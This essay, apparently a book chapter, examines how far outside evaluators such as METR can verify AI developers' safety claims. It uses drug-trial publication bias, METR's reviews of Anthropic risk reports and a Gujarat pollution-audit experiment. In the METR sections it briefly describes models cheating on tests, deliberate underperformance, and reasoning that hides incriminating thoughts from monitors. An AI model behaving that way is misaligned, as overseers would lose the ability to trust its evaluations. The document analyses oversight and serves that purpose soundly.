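
### Antidepressant trials

Estimating a false-pass rate requires a complete set of cases, including unpublished ones. Drug regulators have something close to this, because a company that wants US approval for a drug must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its trials, even those that never appear in a journal. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's judgement of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what journals published about them.

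| FDA's judgement | Published as a success | Published as not a success | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive: 38 trials | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable: 36 trials | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 36 trials that the FDA did not judge positive, 11 appeared in journals as successes, a false-pass rate of 31%. Of the 38 that it judged positive, 37 appeared as successes. A trial published as a success therefore had a 77% chance (37 out of 48) of being one the FDA judged positive, compared with 51% (38 out of 74) for a trial picked at random from the full set.

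Doctors who believed the published results would have been much too confident. Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked successful, and the published effects were on average about a third larger than those in the FDA's data. The FDA had approved all 12 drugs, so the published results mostly overstated the benefits of drugs that worked, rather than making useless drugs look effective.

Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of the gap came from companies and researchers and how much came from journal editors, who may prefer positive results. AI developers publish their own system cards, so editors cannot explain any gap there. But developers may face more scrutiny than a single drug trial does, so their false-pass rate could be higher or lower than 31%.

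Reporting can improve. In 2022, Turner and others found that journals had accurately reported about half of the unsuccessful trials of newer antidepressants, up from about a tenth. The US had meanwhile tightened its rules on registering trials and publishing their results, but the comparison cannot show that the new rules caused the change.

The 2008 figures also show that Grossman and Milgrom's argument works only when readers know which results are missing. Of the 23 unpublished trials, the FDA had judged 22 negative or questionable, so anyone with the FDA's list could have treated a missing paper as bad news and been right 96% of the time. Doctors who had only the journals did not know which papers were missing. Readers of system cards are in the same position when a developer does not list every test it ran.

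## What outside evaluators can see, test and publish

Unlike the FDA, a private AI evaluator cannot make a company hand over all its results. It sees only what the developer agrees to show it, and it may be allowed to publish only what the developer agrees to release. As with a certificate authority, how reliable its signature is depends on what it checked before signing.

### Four parts of an outside attestation

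Suppose the developer in the earlier example asks an outside laboratory to look at its hacking result, and the laboratory states that the model is below the 50-task threshold. The laboratory could have based that statement on a superficial review or a thorough one.

| Part | Thin version | Thorough version |
|---|---|---|
| What the laboratory sees | The developer's finished report | The logs of every run, and the staff who made them |
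| What it tests itself | Nothing | The launch checkpoint, in a harness and with a budget of its own choosing |
| What it takes on the developer's word | The checkpoint, the number of runs and the score | How the developer trained the model |
| What it may publish | A summary that the developer has approved | Its conclusions and evidence, with any redactions marked |

A laboratory can sign the same statement after a thin review or a thorough one. If the review was thin, the laboratory has confirmed only that the report is internally consistent, and an insurer learns little more than it would from the developer's signature. The laboratory would probably have found the unreported run in which the model solved 58 if its review had been thorough.

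Even a thorough evaluator has to trust the developer about some things. It could test a model for months without learning whether the test tasks were in the training data, unless the developer told it or let it inspect the data.

### METR's assurance checklist

METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning, caught many cases of cheating, and judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also sent OpenAI a list of questions, which it called an assurance checklist. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements and monitoring results were not misleading.

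METR needed those answers even though it could read the model's reasoning. If a developer had trained a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, a monitor would find nothing wrong, and METR could not tell from the transcripts whether the model was well behaved or had learned what not to write. An evaluator usually has to ask the developer how it trained the model.

A reader who trusts METR's report on GPT-5 is therefore also trusting OpenAI on some points. METR listed the checklist among its reasons, so readers can at least see that it relied on OpenAI.

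A checklist works better against omissions than against lies. A direct question may prompt a developer to look for a discarded run it never thought to mention, but a developer intent on deceiving will give whatever answer is convenient. In the previous example, one developer in five published a pass whatever its tests found. If the four honest developers missed 40% of unsafe models, a reader could be 81% confident that a model with a reported pass was safe. If a checklist led the honest developers to catch half of the unsafe models they had been missing, that confidence would rise to 86%. Even if they caught all of them, it would reach only 92%, because the dishonest developer would still publish passes for unsafe models.

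### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In most of METR's work for Anthropic, Anthropic has written a document arguing that some risk is low, and METR has judged whether the argument holds up.

For a pilot review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR (2025) its unredacted report on the risk of sabotage. It also shared a draft critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. The test data and the threshold evidence existed before the review began, so Anthropic could hardly have shaped them to please a reviewer. This makes documents that a company wrote for its own decisions better evidence than answers it writes for an outsider.

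The next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, changed while METR was reviewing it. METR received one version dated 11 February 2026 and another on 3 March, and METR (2026) published a review of each, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. If METR had reviewed only the final text, readers could not have told which weaknesses the earlier version contained. METR (2026) could also look beyond Anthropic's evidence, using its own estimate of the model's time horizon and early results from tests it had not yet released.

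#### May 2026: a conclusion without enough support

In May, METR reviewed the section on automated R&D (AI doing research and development by itself) in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

METR found that the section did not adequately support this. The case relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the sample size, how Anthropic framed the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated replies to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing reply as a "no".

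A single miscounted reply matters more in a small survey. Suppose 14% of all staff would say that the model can replace a researcher. A random sample of 20 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. So even if all 20 respondents say that it cannot, a sizeable minority of staff may disagree, and if one of the 20 replies is missing, the evidence against such a minority is slightly weaker.

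METR also thought Anthropic had framed the danger too narrowly, because AI could greatly speed up research before it automated all of it, and that speed-up might also contribute to a catastrophe. It recommended that Anthropic improve the survey and report evidence that would give earlier warning.

METR nevertheless accepted the rating of "very low" because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a major field. A reader who learns only that METR agreed with Anthropic misses most of what the review was for. METR also reviewed an updated text, but advised readers to use its original *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, because that covered the document as METR first received it.

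#### October 2026: a review that Anthropic could veto

Anthropic's next risk report came out in August 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the report's argument about models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it, but did neither. After Anthropic checked the text and commented on it, METR's staff made minor changes to wording and method but did not change their conclusions.

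Even an unused veto affects what readers can infer, because a vetoed review may leave no trace, like the antidepressant trials that were never published in journals. A redaction, by contrast, leaves a visible gap if the evaluator is allowed to mark it. If a developer vetoed every harsh review, the public would see only mild ones and might conclude that its safety case was strong. The publication of METR's critical review in May is some evidence that Anthropic does not do this, but other critical reviews could still have gone unpublished.

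#### November 2026: low risk, but perhaps past a threshold

METR, whose review had the most access, agreed with Anthropic in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, which was a more awkward conclusion for the company than any other review reached.

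METR had read the private version of the August report, which differed from the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

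The disagreement seems to depend on that factor of two, and an estimate of 1.97 is too close to two to settle it. If the error around the estimate were symmetrical, with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be about a 46% chance that the true figure was two or more. Anthropic believed its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would lower that chance somewhat. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible reading of Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close the guess was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

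No outsider could have found this by retesting a model, and a reviewer with only the public report would have had no reason to suspect it. But as METR's access increased between May and November, Anthropic's models also became more capable, and Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in the August report. METR might have reached a less reassuring conclusion in November even without the additional access.

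### Employee-like access

METR did the November work under a closer arrangement with Anthropic. In September 2026, Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment and signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants the public to be able to hold it to account for its decisions, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It asks that evaluators have expertise in how evaluations go wrong and hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

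EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic gave up any veto over them. Anthropic can still require redactions within categories of sensitive information that it defined in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

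Giving up the veto is an improvement on the terms of METR's lightweight review, which came out five days later but which METR had agreed to earlier. It is less clear how much the categories restrain Anthropic, because one such as "information useful to competitors" could cover most of the interesting facts about how a company builds its models, and no outside party judges what falls within it. The November review also describes a broader right to redact any non-public information.

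Anthropic compares the arrangement with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. But a bank examiner works for a regulator that can force a bank to hand over its records. Brinsa notes that Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a similar role for the consulting firm, acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic planned to propose by 15 December how governments could support them.

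Under the conditions METR set in its approach to risk assessment, published on 14 October, it may tell readers whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. METR also kept sole control of its methods and conclusions at Anthropic, according to Brinsa, and took no payment from the company.

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said at a conference on the day of Anthropic's announcement that reviewers need the right expertise as well as access, and that results are hard to compare if everyone uses different methods. She added that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. METR's access seems to have helped more with reading than with testing. Brinsa reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received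 permission to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

METR's main task at Anthropic was to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on the project, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and employees' use of AI.

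METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026, the same day as the review. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

The largest published piece of evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted trends to the index and got different answers depending on the choices it made:

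| Analysis | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval around it | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the third row gives a better idea of how much is unknown. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

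METR did all of this analysis, but Anthropic supplied the scores for its unreleased models, so here too an outside conclusion rests partly on self-attested numbers. These numbers are more reliable than those in a press release would be, because Anthropic uses them to guide its own research and would mislead itself by distorting them. The interviews and staff polls are less reliable. In informal polls, employees said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Staff also disagreed about how much of the company's acceleration came from AI. METR guessed about 80%.

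METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can follow only part of the argument. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

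Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight, because if the missing pages explain how the company got faster, publishing them could speed up its rivals, and the speed of AI research is the risk METR was assessing. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which consideration led to any particular redaction. METR repeated the company's reason without endorsing it, according to Brinsa, and said readers were left to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

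Relying on METR's judgement matters more because the hidden evidence is ambiguous. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to combine it. Another expert might read the same pages and settle on 1.3 times, and no one outside can check.

Within days of the assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, and that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. The summary of an Associated Press story on Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), simplified the finding by giving the factor of two without the range or the restriction to well-specified tasks.

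Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued for a different standard in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Readers who can see the evidence can tell a competent evaluator from a friendly one. Rival companies can learn how others handle the same problems, and outside scientists, who stand to gain much less from faster progress than company employees do, can join the debate.

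She also doubts that "verifying" developers' claims is the right goal yet. Most of their claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, so she would rather evaluators produced new evidence of their own. Her example is METR's report on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, which included an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code. Cotra accepts that trade secrets make complete openness impossible. In the Anthropic assessment, that exception removed most of what mattered to METR, but the conclusion remained.

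### A request from Parliament

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask for an unredacted copy of METR's assessment.

Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), its head for the UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the omitted information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The company called this a trade-off it was still assessing.

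The committee asked again the same day. In a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) requested a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify keeping it from a committee whose job is scrutiny, and said Anthropic's answer added to his concern that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

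Byrne has the stronger argument. White explains in the letter why rivals should not read the evidence, but the committee is not a rival. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, since every additional reader adds some risk, but White does not make that argument in the letter. It is less clear what the committee would gain. If METR and Anthropic's own researchers could not agree on what the evidence means, a group of MPs would need expert help to do better, and could then tell the public only whether it was satisfied. Voters still could not see the evidence, but they would have a second verdict on it from people with different interests.

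### Levels of access and assurance

Descriptions such as "high-access" and "lightweight" help, but each evaluator uses them differently. Two proposals from January 2026 are intended to make the differences comparable.

One of them responds to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that could pose systemic risks. They are exempt if, for example, the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The Code calls for "appropriate access" but doesn't define it.

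Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest three levels that they believe match the Code's different standards:

| Access level | Access to the model | Information about it |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also gets part of what lies behind the answers | Substantial |
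| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings | Comprehensive |

They treat the time allowed for an evaluation as a third aspect of access. More access of each kind should help evaluators miss fewer dangerous abilities, but it also creates security risks and takes up the developer's staff time. They think safeguards already common in other industries could deal with most of these problems.

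METR's work at Anthropic does not fit a single level of that scale, because METR had far more information than most evaluators get but did not test the unreleased models, even as a customer would. An evaluator of hacking ability might instead have a powerful test version of a model but not know how the developer had trained it. A report would be clearer if it graded access to information and access to models separately.

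The other proposal, in *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence an audit can justify. At Level 1, outsiders examine particular AI systems for a limited time, with limited access, and rely heavily on what the company tells them. This is close to the best current practice. At Level 2, auditors see more non-public information, examine the company as well as its models, and rely less on its statements. Level 3 adds deeper checks and more protection against deception. At Level 4, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors, so that countries could rely on it in a treaty. The paper proposes Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

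The placings below are the author's own and come from neither METR nor Brundage and colleagues.

| METR's work | What it rested on | Level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR's own tests and OpenAI's checklist answers | 1 |
| Sabotage report, March 2026 | The report, non-public evidence and METR's own measurements | 1 |
| Automated R&D, May 2026 | One section of a report, non-public evidence and METR's later tests | 1 |
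| Misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report | Below 1 |
| Automated R&D and acceleration, November 2026 | Internal data, the private report and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | 2, for one kind of risk |

The October review falls below Level 1 because METR examined no system and had only Anthropic's account. A good reviewer can still find flaws in an argument from such an account, as METR did in May with little more, but cannot find facts that the argument leaves out. The November work reaches Level 2 because METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones and question the people who produced the numbers. But it covered only one of the risks in the August report, and auditing the whole company at that level would take far more than two and a half people.

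None of this work comes close to Level 3. Anthropic supplied the scores, chose which requests to grant and knew when the evaluators were on site. If someone at Anthropic had wanted to hide a fast-improving model, METR might have caught it through inconsistent data or an interviewee who revealed too much, but it had no reliable way to detect it.

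## Who vouches for the evaluator

If a developer's signature needs an outside check, so does the evaluator's. An accreditation body could check the evaluator, but readers would then have to trust that body, and any government office that supervised it would need checking too. However long the chain, it ends with someone readers trust without further proof, just as a browser's chain of signatures ends with a root certificate that a certificate authority signed for itself.

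### Whether the regress defeats outside attestation

Both kinds of attestation depend in the end on somebody's word, but an outside evaluator's word can be more trustworthy than the developer's. A developer that passes its own model gets to launch a product. An evaluator with no stake in the launch has less reason to mislead, and it could lose the reputation it depends on if it issues a false pass.

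In the earlier example, developers reported 28% of unsafe models as passing, and a reader who saw a reported pass could be 89% sure that the model was safe. Suppose that an outside evaluator must now sign as well. Careful evaluators catch 80% of the false passes and never reject a safe model, but a share c of evaluators will sign anything. The share of unsafe models that get both signatures is then

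0.28 × (c + 0.2 × (1 − c))

| Evaluators that sign anything | Unsafe models with both signatures | Chance that a model with both is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28% | 89% |
| 50% | 17% | 93% |
| 10% | 8% | 97% |
| 0% | 6% | 98% |

Even if half of all evaluators would sign anything, the second signature raises the reader's confidence from 89% to 93%. An overseer who reduced the share of such evaluators from half to a tenth would raise it to 97%. Someone overseeing the overseer could then add only about one more percentage point. Additional checks never produce certainty, but each has less left to correct, so it is reasonable to stop after two or three.

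This calculation assumes that developers are assigned evaluators by chance. If developers choose instead, the one in five who would publish a pass whatever their tests found will look for an evaluator that signs anything. As long as lenient evaluators can take on all these clients, it hardly matters how few such evaluators there are. If one evaluator in ten is lenient, the reader's confidence would be 97% with chance assignment but only about 91% if developers chose.

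How much an evaluator can lose also depends on who can punish it. WoSign's customers were websites, but Mozilla could ruin its business by removing it from the list of certificate issuers that Firefox trusts. No one keeps a comparable list of AI evaluators. If a client can replace its evaluator, the evaluator may lose more by being strict than by making mistakes.

### What independence consists of

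ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, but doesn't specify how control works in practice. A company that selects its evaluator can pick a lenient one. If it also pays the evaluator, it can reward leniency, and if it can dismiss the evaluator, it can punish an unfavorable report. Evaluators may also go easy on people they socialize with, without noticing.

The last problem, auditors' closeness to their clients, is the hardest to regulate. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If this fully explained biased audits, changing how auditors are hired and paid would achieve little. Duflo and colleagues tested such changes on factories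 in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to send the regulator a yearly audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

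Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

In 2009, the researchers and the regulator began a two-year experiment with all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions. About half continued under the old rules. For the rest, they changed four things:

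1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

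Near the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' figures with independent measurements in both groups. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

| Readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles, auditors: just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles, colleges: just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
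| All pollutants: auditors falsely reported a reading as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors mostly reported figures slightly below the limit, which were less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the auditors' readings still clustered under the limit more than the colleges' did. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest firms.

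The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the comparison plants. A few very dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference, which fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

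The regulator's habits probably explain why. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when the plant was less than 50% over. More truthful audits changed behaviour mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay mattered. They also argue the changes depend on each other. Without rechecks, auditors could take the higher fee without doing better work. Without random assignment, auditors could still win clients by being known as lenient. And an auditor assigned at random will still cut corners if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, against very tentative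 estimated benefits of $7,300.

### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. The most useful lesson for AI may be that Gujarat's existing safeguards had failed. Auditors were certified, could serve a client only for a limited time and risked being struck off, yet false reporting was widespread while factories chose and paid their own auditors.

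Random rechecks would be easy to adopt for test scores. Suppose a second laboratory repeated a random fifth of an evaluator's tests. If the evaluator had skewed the results of five tests, the second laboratory would have a 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, chance of repeating at least one of those tests. The second laboratory would need the same checkpoint and tasks, so the developer would have to preserve them.

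Rechecks work less well for judgements than for measurements. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same technology, but two competent evaluators can read the same evidence and disagree about whether a risk is low. Paying them for agreement might do harm, because each would have a reason to guess what the other would say.

Assigning AI evaluators at random would be harder than assigning auditors in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Few organisations can test the most capable AI models, and some of them may have ties to a rival developer. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company works. For auditors with that problem, Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments. An outside body could appoint an evaluator for, say, three years and pay it from a levy on all developers. Each developer could reject one or two candidates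 but not dismiss the one appointed. The developer would still have some choice, but much less than it has now.

Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory. If nobody can delay or restrict a model after a bad report, accurate evaluations may inform the public without changing what developers do.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised to set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and form a board committee to evaluate reports from its internal and external auditors. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that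 the controls are supposed to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment and prevent it from hacking other systems.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
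| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check whether it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

Each company hires its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old rules. It also writes the standards its controls have to meet, so an auditor could confirm that a company follows weak standards perfectly. The company must hire the auditor a month before the deadline for those standards, but the audit itself has no deadline.

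The auditor assesses only whether a company's controls work, which need not involve testing a model. In the hacking example, an auditor might confirm that the developer has a procedure for capture-the-flag tests and follows it, without finding out whether the model can solve 40 tasks or 58.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, writes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026). Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One could hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the largest risks. The gap is real, although Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

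The companies had a large part in writing the accord. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the leaders had drafted its principles, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Zuckerberg described it as a start, and the text says its steps might later become law. An audit by a firm the company chose can still find honest mistakes, but it offers much less protection against a company that wants to hide something, because that company can look for a lenient auditor.

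### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator? | Who pays it? | Who can end its work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, new rules | Chance | A central pool | The researchers and the regulator |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company | Each company |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR's donors | Anthropic or METR |

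METR is more financially independent than an ordinary auditor. It relies mainly on donations, takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier developers, though it does use a significant number of free tokens from developers. An angry developer could not cut METR's salaries, but it could withhold tokens and, more seriously, access to the unreleased models and internal data that METR needs for its most valuable work. This gives developers some of the same power as a paying client.

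#### The case against METR's independence

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited bank supervisors as a precedent when he promised in September 2026 to embed evaluators such as METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR could not play that role because it was not independent, it had too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had.

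Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosted some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants.

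Other critics object to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members see advanced AI as a grave danger. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to join METR.

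These ties could bias an evaluator in different directions. Friendships at a company might make an evaluator lenient, while a belief that AI threatens humanity might make the same evaluator harsh. The two biases might not cancel out. An evaluator who fears AI in general but has friends at the company they consider most careful might be too harsh on its rivals and too lenient with that company.

#### The replies

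METR told Curi that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. These points explain why the ties exist, but they do not show that the ties are harmless. Banning all of them, however, would exclude many of the most capable evaluators.

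METR's published work is a better defence. In May it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a claim about risk, and in November it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's thresholds. An evaluator that had come to agree with the company about everything would probably have published neither finding. METR also warned readers that Anthropic had redacted much of its evidence.

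Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings a month after Gyges wrote, which answers part of the criticism about authority. But Anthropic set those terms, and no law prevents it from changing them. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said that it had not meant to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability", and that nobody should consider its early work on GPT-4 and Claude to be audits. Gyges is right that METR is not a bank supervisor, but it has told the public things that Anthropic had not.

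Embedding could weaken that record over time. METR's staff can notice more when they work among the people they assess, but critical findings would then disappoint more of their colleagues. METR says it discloses any conflicts of interest it cannot remove. Readers can then discount a report, but they have no good way of knowing by how much.

Accenture, which Anthropic chose for a similar role, has a different weakness. Its consultants are less likely to share a social circle with Anthropic's researchers, but in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to help Accenture's clients adopt Claude. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in it, but this does not rule out a partner that earns money when customers buy Anthropic's models. Desai's proposal that assessors disclose commercial relationships before they start work would at least tell readers about that interest.

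### Who could oversee the evaluators

#### Accreditation

Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews, with accreditation where appropriate. Accreditation would help an insurer that cannot judge a laboratory's competence. It would do less to stop a competent laboratory from skewing its results, as Gujarat's certified auditors did.

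It also requires agreement on what competent work looks like, which is easier to reach for ordinary business software than for tests of catastrophic risk. Desai points to a joint scheme from AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The scheme combines an established examination of a company's controls with technical tests that assessors repeat every quarter. She also warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller developers.

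#### An overseer of auditors

The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board decides who may audit companies with publicly traded shares, investigates auditors and fines them. An equivalent body for AI could repeat a sample of evaluators' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and strike off evaluators who signed false results. With only six companies in the accord, it could check every audit.

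But the PCAOB did not change who hires the auditor. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission had argued unsuccessfully for making companies change auditors regularly.

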